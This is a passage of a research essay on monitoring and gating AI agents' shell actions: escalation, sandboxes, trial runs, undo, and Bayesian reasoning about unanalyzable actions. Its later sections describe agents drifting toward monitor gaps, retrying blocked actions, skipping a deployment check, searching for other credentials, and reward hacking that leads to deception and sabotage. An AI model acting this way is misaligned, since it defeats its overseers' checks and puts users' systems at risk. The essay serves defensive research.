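
The model corrected three false alarms, all about harmless uses of `rsync`, a program that copies files between machines. Three commands are too few to establish an improvement (*p* = 0.25). On a separate set of 300 harmless tasks, adding the model reduced blocked commands from 7 to 1.

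Detection could not have improved, because the 53 dangerous commands that both versions missed had all received an "allow" score and never reached the model. Escalation can correct a monitor's misses only if the monitor flags them as uncertain. This is another reason to prefer an explicit "unknown" verdict to a silent pass.

Sending every command to the model did not work well either. When the same model judged all 549 commands on its own, it blocked 67.27% of the dangerous ones and 11.25% of the harmless ones, worse than CARE on both counts.

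Other monitors let the model overrule the rules in the opposite direction, toward stricter verdicts. In Yang (2026), *AgentTrust*, the monitor can consult a model about actions that are ambiguous under its rules, and it adopts the stricter verdict. The model can therefore catch dangerous actions that the rules would have let through with a warning, but it cannot correct a false alarm. When Yang had the model judge every action, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% and overall accuracy fell to 88.0%.

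The second version, which Yang published a month later, lets the model intervene only when it is confident. On a set of 630 actions, this reduced misses from 6.1% with rules alone to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. Yang argues that a model is needed to judge some actions because a harmless action and a harmful one can have nearly the same text. A command that uploads data may be sending routine usage statistics or stealing a customer database, and a text pattern that blocks the theft would also block the statistics.

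Codex has a similar arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a separate reviewer agent can take the user's place when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trying to complete the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Separating the roles removes that conflict, but it gives the reviewer no information about an unread script.

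### When nobody has the missing fact

Some of the facts missing from a monitor's analysis are already on the machine, such as the value of `OUT` or the text of `clean.sh`. Software can look these up faster than a person and without tiring, so asking a person mainly compensates for a limitation in the monitor. Human review is most useful when the missing facts are known only to people. For example, only the user can say whether "clean up" was supposed to include the old test results, and a colleague may be the only one who knows that another team uses the same directory.

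Sometimes nobody knows what an action will do before it runs. Suppose `clean.sh` downloads a program from a server and runs it. The server may return something different each time, so reading the script does not reveal what will run. If nothing a reviewer can learn would change the decision, asking one wastes time. Approval may also make the action look safer than it is, because the record shows that someone checked it.

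A reviewer may still know how much is at stake. Suppose the script has a 20% chance of being harmful. Under the invented costs, the expected cost is 20 for running it and 8 for blocking it, so the gate should block it. But the user may know that the machine is a disposable test server, where a harmful action would cost 5 instead of 100. Running the script then has an expected cost of 1, so the user has a good reason to allow it despite knowing no more about the script than the monitor does.

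A person can also accept a risk on their own behalf, which a monitor cannot do for them. Their acceptance justifies running the action only if they understand that its effects are unknown and have the authority to risk whatever it might damage. For example, a developer can reasonably risk their own scratch files, but not a customer's records.

### What a useful request contains

Hossain and colleagues designed their approval screen to repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action that will run, state the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence. The screen should also show where evidence is missing. If the action's arguments change after the review, the monitor must check the action again. They warn that reviewers may trust a confident but wrong statement in the screen's summary, and they propose testing whether people notice deliberately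 false ones.

For an unanalyzed action, the most useful part of the request is often the missing fact. Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, developed a way to find it. Let *I* be what an analyzer has established about a program and *φ* the condition under which the program is correct. If *I* proves neither *φ* nor its opposite, the analyzer looks for two statements that are consistent with *I*:

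- a statement Γ such that *I* and Γ together prove *φ*
- a statement Υ such that *I* and Υ together prove that *φ* is false

It then asks the user whether Γ always holds or whether Υ can ever occur, starting with whichever should be easier to answer. If the reply does not settle the matter, it computes new questions. For (b), the questions would be "Is `OUT` a directory inside the project?" and "Is `OUT` a path outside the project?"

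Dillig and colleagues tested the method with 49 professional programmers on 11 short C programs. Each program had a warning that the analyzer could not resolve, and the programmers had to decide whether the warning reported a real bug.

| | Correct | Wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without questions | 32.9% | 51.1% | 293 s |
| With questions | 89.6% | 7.3% | 55 s |

In an example based on the Unix program `chroot`, one of the researchers, working without the method, needed about half an hour to establish that the warning was false. With it, the programmers had to decide only whether one variable was always greater than zero after a loop, which they could tell from three lines of code. However, a wrong answer from the user can lead the analyzer to a wrong conclusion. The programmers also had the advantage of seeing the relevant code, whereas a question about `OUT` helps only if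 the user can find out its value.

One answer from the user may resolve several unknowns. *Effective Interactive Resolution of Static Analysis Alarms* (Zhang, Grigore and colleagues, 2017) describes Ursa, a system that first asks the questions that could resolve the most alarms. On eight Java programs, Ursa eliminated 74% of the false alarms, an average of 12 per question. If an agent uses the variable `OUT` in ten commands, a monitor that asks for its value once can avoid nine more prompts, provided the value does not change. The user may also read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer of them.

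The request should also explain the consequences of a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. For (b), a prompt might report that `OUT` is set to `build`, that Git does not track the files there, and that no backup exists. A user who meant to delete generated files would probably approve, but one who kept notes in that directory would not.

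A choice between "allow" and "deny" may be too narrow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes interfaces that let users edit an action before approving it or attach comments to their answer. A user could replace `"$OUT"` with `build/`, turning (b) into (a). One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. Users can explain a refusal by stating the limit in a comment, such as "do not delete anything outside `build/`", and the gate can apply it to later actions if the monitor can check it.

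Reviewers also need to be able to answer "I don't know." Dillig and colleagues allowed this answer because programmers cannot always settle a question, and their system then looked for a different question. If no other question would help, or if nobody replies, the gate needs a rule for the verdict that remains unknown. The first version of AgentTrust returns a "review" verdict when it cannot reach the model, which holds the action and sends it to a person or a second policy.

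## Allowing unanalyzed actions under limits

A gate that receives an unknown verdict can also let the action run. "Allowing" can mean three different things, and each needs its own justification:

- *Plain allowing* runs the action with no further check. It makes sense if running the action has a lower expected loss than blocking or reviewing it.
- *Checked running* adds tests that stop the action before it breaks the policy. It needs a test that the gate can compute at that moment, and a way to stop the action in time.
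- *Bounded running* limits what the action can damage. It needs a limit that holds whatever the action does, and a worst case within that limit that the user can accept.

OpenAI's Codex can allow a command with or without limits. The sandbox restricts any command that runs inside it, but a rule set to `allow` lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

### The case for plain allowing

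Suppose an agent runs 10,000 unread scripts like (c), `./clean.sh`, on a disposable test server, and one of them sets the work back by an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each script and made no mistakes would need about 83 hours to prevent that loss. Review would be worthwhile only if the harmful script set the work back by more than 83 hours.

When harm is rare, most alarms are also false, as *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges about its own monitor. The available checks may also prevent little harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 682 tasks designed to tempt it into harm. Without an approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm and the agent safely completed 57.4%. With each of five approval systems that judge commands from text, harm fell only to between 14.8% and 18.8%, while safe completion fell to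 between 44.0% and 53.1%.

The weakness of plain allowing is that it depends on estimates of the rate and size of harm. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes a record of about 30,000 similar runs without harm, and someone must have been in a position to notice any harm. The size is also easy to underestimate. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that show whether the user could recover, 40% describe permanent loss. People probably report serious accidents more often than minor ones, so the share of all mistakes that cause permanent loss is likely to be lower.

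### Hybrid type checking

Programming languages have a well-developed form of checked running. A *type* describes the values that part of a program may take, such as "integer". Flanagan (2006), in *Hybrid Type Checking*, lets programmers attach any condition to a type, such as "an integer from 0 to 9" or "a sorted array". When a program passes a value of type *S* to a function that requires type *T*, the checker has to determine whether every value that fits *S* also fits *T*. No algorithm can always do this, so the checker has a time limit and three possible answers:

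1. **Yes.** It has proved that every such value fits, and it leaves the code unchanged.
2. **No.** It has proved that some value does not fit, and it rejects the program.
3. **Maybe.** It has proved neither in time. It accepts the program but inserts a *cast*, a test of the actual value just before the function receives it.

The checker would exclude some correct programs if it rejected every "maybe", and programmers would struggle to predict which ones. If it accepted them all without a test, violations would get through. With casts, the checker accepts every correct program, and the casts never fail in those programs. The checker may also accept an incorrect program, but a cast then stops any run that would violate a type.

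In one of Flanagan's examples, a function copies an *n* by *m* matrix into a list that must have length *n* × *m*. Three versions of the code create lists of different lengths:

- **Length *n* × *m*.** The answer is yes.
- **Length *m* × *n*.** A checker that knows that the order of multiplication does not matter answers yes. A weaker one answers maybe and adds a cast that always passes.
- **Length *m* × *m*.** This is a bug. The checker may find a counterexample by trying a few numbers, and reject the program. Otherwise, the cast catches the bug the first time the function produces a list of the wrong length.

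A weaker checker therefore makes programs slower and reveals bugs later, but it does not let violations through. Flanagan still warns against abusing casts and wants the checker to give a definite answer in most cases. A failed cast also supplies a counterexample that could help the compiler's developers improve the checker. The Sage language (Gronski, Knowles and colleagues, 2006), which is built on this method, includes a database of relations between types that turned out to be false.

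### Checking (b) and (c) as they run

For (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, and the policy "delete only inside the project", a monitor that has only the text must answer maybe. The gate can then insert a test just before the deletion, when `OUT` has a value. If the project is in `/home/ana/app`, the test gives these results:

| Value of `OUT` | Path it leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `build` | `/home/ana/app/build` | `rm` runs |
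| `/home/ana` | `/home/ana` | Blocked |
| `build/../../notes` | `/home/ana/notes` | Blocked |
| (empty) | None | Blocked |

The test is easy because it checks one value of `OUT`, while the original question covered every value it might have. The test must resolve links and `..` before comparing paths, or it would accept the value in the third row, which begins with `build`. Even then, it would miss a mishandled junction inside `build`.

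No single value determines what (c) will do. A similar problem arises in Flanagan's system when a program passes a function instead of a number, because no test can cover every future call. The system wraps the function and checks its inputs and outputs on each call. AgentBouncer similarly checks the system calls that scripts make. But stopping a script at its fifth file change leaves the first four in place.

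### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), determined which policies are within reach of a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor cannot use information about the program's future, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

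- The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a partial run violates the policy, every continuation of it does too.
- Every run that violates the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some particular bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is "send nothing after reading a file", which a monitor can enforce with only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program at any attempt to send.

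"The website eventually restarts" is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still restart the website. A monitor that can only stop actions therefore cannot guarantee the restart. It also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds," because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

Some policies on information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a file containing someone's salary and then posts "done". If it would have posted "done" whatever the file contained, a reader learns nothing about the salary from the message. If it would have posted "failed" for any salary above $100,000, a reader who knows this can infer that the salary is no higher than that. The agent takes the same steps in this run in both cases, which differ only in what it would have done with another file. Barke and Murali's list of policies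 for agents includes one of this kind, which forbids an output from depending on content from a source marked as potential junk.

A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, such as "send nothing after reading a file". This policy is another over-approximation, because it blocks the harmless "done" as well as the revealing one. It works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send and the program cannot tamper with the monitor.

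*More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, studies monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones. A gate has this power if it can hold back a command's effects, inspect them, and then release or discard them.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do without analyzing it. If the operating system lets a command write only inside the project, (b) cannot delete the user's home directory, whatever `OUT` holds, but it can still delete the project's source code. A sandbox therefore makes an unknown action acceptable only if the user could tolerate losing everything the action can reach.

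Choosing the limits is difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that a poorly fitting sandbox was a factor in 41 of its 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds. The agent's software then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Other sandboxes left project files or credentials within the agent's reach.

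Limits can be looser if the changes are provisional. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that captures a program's file changes, which can then be committed, discarded or kept for later.

### Trial runs

In a *trial run*, the gate runs the action somewhere its effects are provisional and inspects them before deciding. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, does this for shell commands:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
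2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, records the system calls, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, and reads of credentials.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

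The main test closely resembles (c). In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only what it is supposed to do.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
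| Caper's model, without a report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but only observing them let the model tell dangerous tools from harmless ones. On the 682 other tasks, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but safe completion also fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, and the model's decision typically took about three seconds.

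A trial shows only one run, and a script may behave differently at another time or on another machine. Caper reduces this problem by keeping the result of the trial instead of running the command again, so the effects it inspected are the ones that are applied. A change that causes damage later, such as an altered startup file, may still look minor in the report.

Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, replaces the model's judgment with formal rules. It labels files by sensitivity and updates the labels as data moves. If a program reads a secret file and then writes another file, Tether treats the second file as secret, even if the program copied nothing into it. A proxy holds each network request until the rules permit it.

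In tests on recorded sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 benign runs. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 315 of the attacks and 155 of the benign runs, and it missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Some of Tether's false alarms came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a directory, including any secret ones.

The perfect score applies only to actions that Tether can trace. It does not cover background processes, database queries, or harm that looks like ordinary work, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that detecting the harm requires judging content in 28.2% of one benchmark's runs and 22.1% of the other's. They also refined the rules by testing them on benchmark sessions, so performance on new tasks may be worse. The guarantee assumes that the operating system's kernel, the tracing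 software and the proxy work correctly. A trial can also time out without an answer, and the evaluation counted such runs as allowed.

### Undo

With undo, the action takes effect first and the system reverses it if someone finds a problem. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, gives one reason to prefer this to a trial. While changes are held in a separate layer for the user to commit, other programs cannot use them, and changes to some system settings do not take effect at all. NaSh would instead change the real files and save the old versions in a log.

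A system may need to *compensate* for actions other than file changes, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent reverts a group of them depending on a measure of severity.

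Undo mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could reverse effects outside the agent.

Undo also works only if someone notices the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them and shows the agent what each command changed so that it can undo mistakes. Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other 3, it took the damage to be part of the job, for instance when a deployment script deleted the source directory, but the user could still review the changes before committing them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and 99% of the tasks succeeded.

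Wu and colleagues got a less favorable result on their 102 dangerous tasks. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. The agent went back in 66 of the YoloFS runs, and 33 of the 36 runs in which it never did ended in harm. A user's final review could still catch some of this damage, but the comparison suggests that agents are poor judges of the effects of the commands they propose.

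### Does reversibility make analysis unnecessary?

If the gate can undo an action, the only loss from a mistake is the effort of undoing it, so analyzing the action beforehand may seem unnecessary. A smaller loss also lets the gate run actions that are less likely to be harmless. Suppose running a harmless action scores +1 and handling an unknown scores −1. Reducing the loss for a harmful action from 100 to 2 then lowers the required probability of harmlessness from 98% to 33%. Auto mode allows edits inside a project without checking them for a similar reason.

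The argument is sound for edits like these, where the tool call shows the change. For an unknown action, it assumes reversibility, which the monitor could not establish. Whether a script's effects are reversible depends on what the script does, so reversibility is as hard to determine as any other semantic property. If (c) might do anything, it might email the user's files to a stranger, which can't be undone. Any assurance of reversibility has to come from the script's environment, such as a snapshot of every disk the script can write to and a block on every connection it could use.

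*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A disclosed secret can never meet the last requirement, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files, rather than offering to undo the read. A trial run can hold a message back, but if a script needs the reply to continue, the gate must either send the message or invent a reply. Discarding the script's file changes does not recall a sent message, and with an invented reply, the trial may no longer show what the script would really do.

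Undoing an agent's action can also erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. Dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also deleted a row that another user had added. Merging the file versions kept later edits in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. Compensating actions can leave losses too. For example, a refund does not make up for the time the customer went without the money.

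Many agent tools have effects of this kind. Waghmare and Sufi assigned 536 tools to five classes and put 62.1% in the lowest, mainly tools that only read data. They put 115 of the other 203 in the highest class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, and moved 67 tools to a higher class and 6 to a lower one.

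*Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible external actions. This is practical when the action is a visible request to send an email, but not when the email is one of many possible effects of an unread script. In that case, the gate can run the script with the network blocked and ask the user only if the script tries to connect.

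## Agents that adapt to an analyzer's gaps

Researchers usually measure a monitor's error rates on a fixed set of actions, but a working agent's actions can shift toward the monitor's gaps, the kinds of action that the monitor misjudges or cannot judge. This can happen when the agent's next action depends on what the monitor did with the last one, or when its developer has trained it on tasks that it could complete only by getting past a check.

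### The selection argument

The argument that agents will drift toward the gaps has three premises:

1. The monitor has systematic gaps. It fails on certain kinds of harmful action nearly every time, instead of failing on a random few of every kind.
2. Some process makes actions that pass more common and actions that the gate blocks less common.
3. Harmful actions in the gaps pass more often than other harmful actions.

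If all three hold, a growing share of harmful actions will be in the analyzer's gaps. More harmful actions will run than expected from earlier tests, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

The first premise fits static analysis well, because an analyzer normally gives the same program the same verdict. Zhang (2026) makes a similar point about software tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Random errors average out over many attempts, but a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time.

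An agent can drift toward an analyzer's gaps quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of an agent's harmful actions fall in a gap where the gate lets everything run, and that the gate also lets through 5% of the rest. In total, 14.5% run. Suppose also that each kind of action then becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passed. After one round, 69% of the harmful actions are in the gap and 71% of all harmful actions run. After two rounds, 98% run. The calculation does not depend on what the agent wants, so the argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive.

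A change of model can also make old error rates obsolete. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write software patches that passed a task's tests without solving the task. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of them, with the same tests. Some of the differences may be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% for differences on inputs that the task description mentions. Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. A monitor's miss rate likewise depends on both the monitor and the agent it watches.

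### Retrying after a denial

A blocked agent often tries another way to finish its task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. The check was part of the deployment process, not an action monitor, but an agent could respond to a monitor the same way. In another case, an agent failed to log in and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Both agents were apparently trying to do what the user had asked.

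Retrying raises the chance of a miss even if the agent learns nothing from each denial. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful version of an action, an agent that tries up to five versions, stopping when one passes, will get one through 41% of the time. But agents also recover from false alarms by restating a harmless action until it passes.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both effects in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks. It also raised the success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

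### Training that rewards passing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes the behavior behind high scores more likely. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A monitor can influence this training even if the grader gives no reward for passing the monitor. If the monitor blocks actions during training and a blocked action causes the task to fail, the actions it allows will tend to earn higher scores.

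*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed that a weak grader can cause reward hacking. Its tasks describe some trains, state which ones go east, and ask for a general rule that explains why. The weak grader checked only whether an answer classified those trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter grader also renamed the trains, so a list failed but a real rule still worked. The researchers trained two copies of a model that differed only in the grader used for training. In the copy trained with the weak grader, a gap between the scores from the two graders appeared midway through training and kept growing, while in the other copy it stayed near zero.

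Developers of coding agents report similar behavior. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned rewards by finding existing solutions left in the training environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the same problem and warns that training can reinforce it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) closed some known leaks and then examined which shortcuts coincided with success. About 60% of all training runs passed the tests, compared with 72% of runs that retrieved an existing solution and 41% of runs that tampered with the evaluation software. Agents may tamper more often on hard tasks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of each shortcut, but they suggest that training in this environment would have favored retrieval over tampering.

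Reward hacking may also have wider effects. For its November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits and then trained it in coding environments used for the company's production models. The model learned to exploit the graders, then also deceived and attempted sabotage in other settings. The study suggests that selection can produce a model that deceives, although the selection argument does not assume an intention to deceive.

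### When accepted errors grow

Training on a flawed grader does not always make reward hacking more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when it does, for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer. Let *p* be the probability that the grader accepts an answer and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50% to 80% while *q* rises from 20% to 60%, the average score improves, but correct answers fall from 40% to 32%.

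Their condition for *q* to grow uses three directions in which training can change the model's parameters. Let *c*, *e* and *r* be the directions that most increase the (log) probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Then *q* grows exactly when

(*e* − *c*)·(*c* − *r*) + *q*|*e* − *c*|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q* if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can help produce more accepted errors. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor errors over correct answers. If the first term is instead negative and outweighs the second, the share of errors shrinks.

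The outcome therefore depends on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In one simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were. In a test with a small language model, the grader checked only the last two digits of each answer, and every prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

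Moya and colleagues also prove that detecting accepted errors requires information from outside the training record, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When the researchers checked the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

A gate's log has the same limitation if it records only which actions the gate passed or blocked. If the log also records unknown as a separate verdict, a drift toward gaps that the monitor can detect would appear as a rising share of unknowns. A drift toward gaps that it cannot detect would still look like an improvement, because fewer actions would raise alarms.

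Zhang's experiment is the main evidence against rapid drift. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests rewarded some wrong programs throughout the 400 training steps, but the share of such programs did not grow in two model families and declined in the third. The choice of tests made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points to the main model's performance on new tasks. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, so Zhang interprets the results as training selecting errors the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests.

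These results may differ from those of Helff and colleagues because the gaps are of different kinds. Listing the eastbound trains works on every task, so a model can learn it once and reuse it. In Zhang's largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which left little for a model to generalize. If this explanation is right, a monitor that passes every unread script has the more dangerous kind of gap, because an agent can exploit it in almost any task. Model size and training time may also matter, and Zhang makes no claims beyond the scale of the experiment.

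### Outsiders who steer the agent

An agent may also read instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page, email or file. The outsider can try many versions and keep those that work. In this case the outsider intends to deceive, but the agent may not.

Hossain and colleagues tested their Ledger monitor against an adaptive attack strategy. The monitor's recall on violations that arise from a combination of steps fell from 86.2% (69 of 80) to 75.0% (60 of 80), while false alerts stayed at 5 in 120. With the monitor as a gate, malicious runs with unsafe effects rose from 6 to 12 of 120. The researchers had fixed the strategy before the test, so it could not respond to the monitor's verdicts. An attacker who can adapt to those verdicts might succeed more often, and the researchers do not claim that the monitor is robust against such an attacker.

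### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether an agent's actions become harder for a static analyzer to judge after denials or training. The training studies concern graders, which score finished work, and the Ledger tracks the history of files instead of analyzing programs. A direct test would compare the share of unanalyzable actions on the same tasks with and without the analyzer in place.

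Drift could be faster with a gate than with a grader, because a gate gives an agent feedback on individual actions rather than a single score at the end. It could also be slower, because a deployed model does not usually change its parameters between sessions and may lose whatever it learns from a denial when the session ends. That protection disappears if the developer later trains a model on records of successful sessions.

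### Mistaken agents and adaptive agents

One objection to the selection argument is that most harmful actions by today's agents are mistakes, and a mistaken agent is not looking for gaps in the analyzer. Althoubi's method is explicitly for "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one", and Althoubi says an agent that games the check needs a sandbox instead. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, planted instructions and a model with goals of its own. In March 2026, it had examples of the first two from internal testing and had tuned auto mode's classifier to them, but it had not seen a model with goals of its own cause dangerous actions in practice.

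The objection holds for isolated mistakes. An agent that misremembers a directory's name did not choose that error to exploit a gap in the monitor, so error rates from a fixed test are a reasonable guide to its first attempt.

But an agent can be both mistaken and adaptive. The agent that skipped the deployment check may have believed that the check was unimportant, and it still adapted to the denial. Althoubi's case for refusing also relies on adaptation, since the agent has to retry or repair refused actions. An agent that can change an action until it passes may end up with a safer version or with one that the monitor misjudges.

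Training can also concentrate an agent's honest mistakes in the analyzer's gaps. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions by mistake and the monitor catches 90. If training eliminates 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10, the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. Yet the number of harmful actions that run falls from 100 to 20 without a gate, and stays at 10 with a gate that blocks the actions the monitor catches. A rising miss rate is therefore not enough to show that an agent is doing more damage, because damage depends on how many harmful actions run.

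### Is being unanalyzable evidence of harm?

If harmful actions drift toward the gaps, it may seem reasonable to treat an unanalyzable action as suspicious. How suspicious depends on how often harmless actions are unanalyzable too. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm, given "unknown" = prior odds of harm × P(unknown | harmful) / P(unknown | harmless).

Antivirus software provides data on a similar question. *Packing* compresses or encrypts a program so that its original code appears only when it runs, which hides it from static analysis. Malware writers use packing to avoid detection, but ordinary companies use it to protect intellectual property and prevent license abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined programs that a security company had collected from customers over three years. About 75% of the malicious programs and up to 50% of the harmless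 ones were packed. An earlier study of 3 million downloads found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones.

With packing rates of 75% for malicious programs and 50% for harmless ones, packing multiplies the odds that a program is malicious by 1.5. If 1% of all programs are malicious, about 1.5% of packed programs are. Among 10,000 programs, a rule that blocked everything packed would stop 75 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,950 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 66 harmless programs for each malicious one. With the rates from the earlier study, packing would be almost no evidence that a program is malicious.

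Many antivirus products nevertheless treated packing as strong evidence that a program was malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial tool, and submitted them to a service that runs many antivirus products. Of these programs, 564 were flagged as malicious by more than ten products. The researchers also trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of tools and malicious programs packed with another. It learned to distinguish the tools instead of distinguishing harmless programs from malicious ones.

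Such errors can also reinforce themselves. Researchers often use antivirus verdicts to label training data, so a harmless packed program may enter the next classifier's training set as malware. A monitor that learned from its gate's past refusals would have the same problem.

The evidence for agents is much more limited. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, violations were three times as likely as harmless actions to receive an unknown verdict, but there were only eight unknown verdicts.

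Adaptation can raise this ratio only up to a limit. Suppose 1% of all actions are harmful and 10% of harmless actions are unanalyzable. Even if every harmful action were unanalyzable, harmful actions would be only 10 times as likely as harmless ones to be unanalyzable, and about 9% of unanalyzable actions would be harmful. If only 0.1% of harmless actions were unanalyzable, the ratio could reach 1,000, and about 91% of unanalyzable actions could be harmful.

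The fact that an action can't be analyzed is therefore strong evidence of harm only where harmless actions can usually be analyzed. This can be true of a tool that accepts only narrow requests, because agents doing ordinary work then have no reason to write unusual ones. In a general shell, where variables and scripts are routine, the evidence is weak, but it can still change a decision near a threshold. If a gate sends actions to a reviewer when the probability of harm exceeds 1%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises an action from 0.9% to 1.3%, enough to send it to review.

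### What each response rewards

The gate's response to unknown actions determines whether the gap gives an agent an advantage. The table extends the invented example, in which 10% of harmful actions start in the gap and 5% of the other harmful actions get through. Its figures are for a monitor that recognizes every action in the gap as unknown. The reviewer who catches 13.6% performs like the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

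| Response to unknown actions | Harmful actions that run at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 14.5% | 71% | 98% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 13.1% | 59% | 84% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who catches 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Refuse | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

Actions in the analyzer's gap have the greatest advantage when the monitor simply allows them. A sandbox still lets them run, so the advantage remains, but it limits the damage they can do. A trial run checks a command's effects instead of the command itself, so selection would then favor harmful effects that the inspection misses.

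If the reviewer approves nearly everything, escalation rewards agents for using actions the monitor cannot analyze. At the start, such a reviewer looks only slightly better than no reviewer, and after two rounds most harmful actions still run. Agents lose this advantage if the reviewer is as strict about unknown actions as the monitor is about the actions it can analyze.

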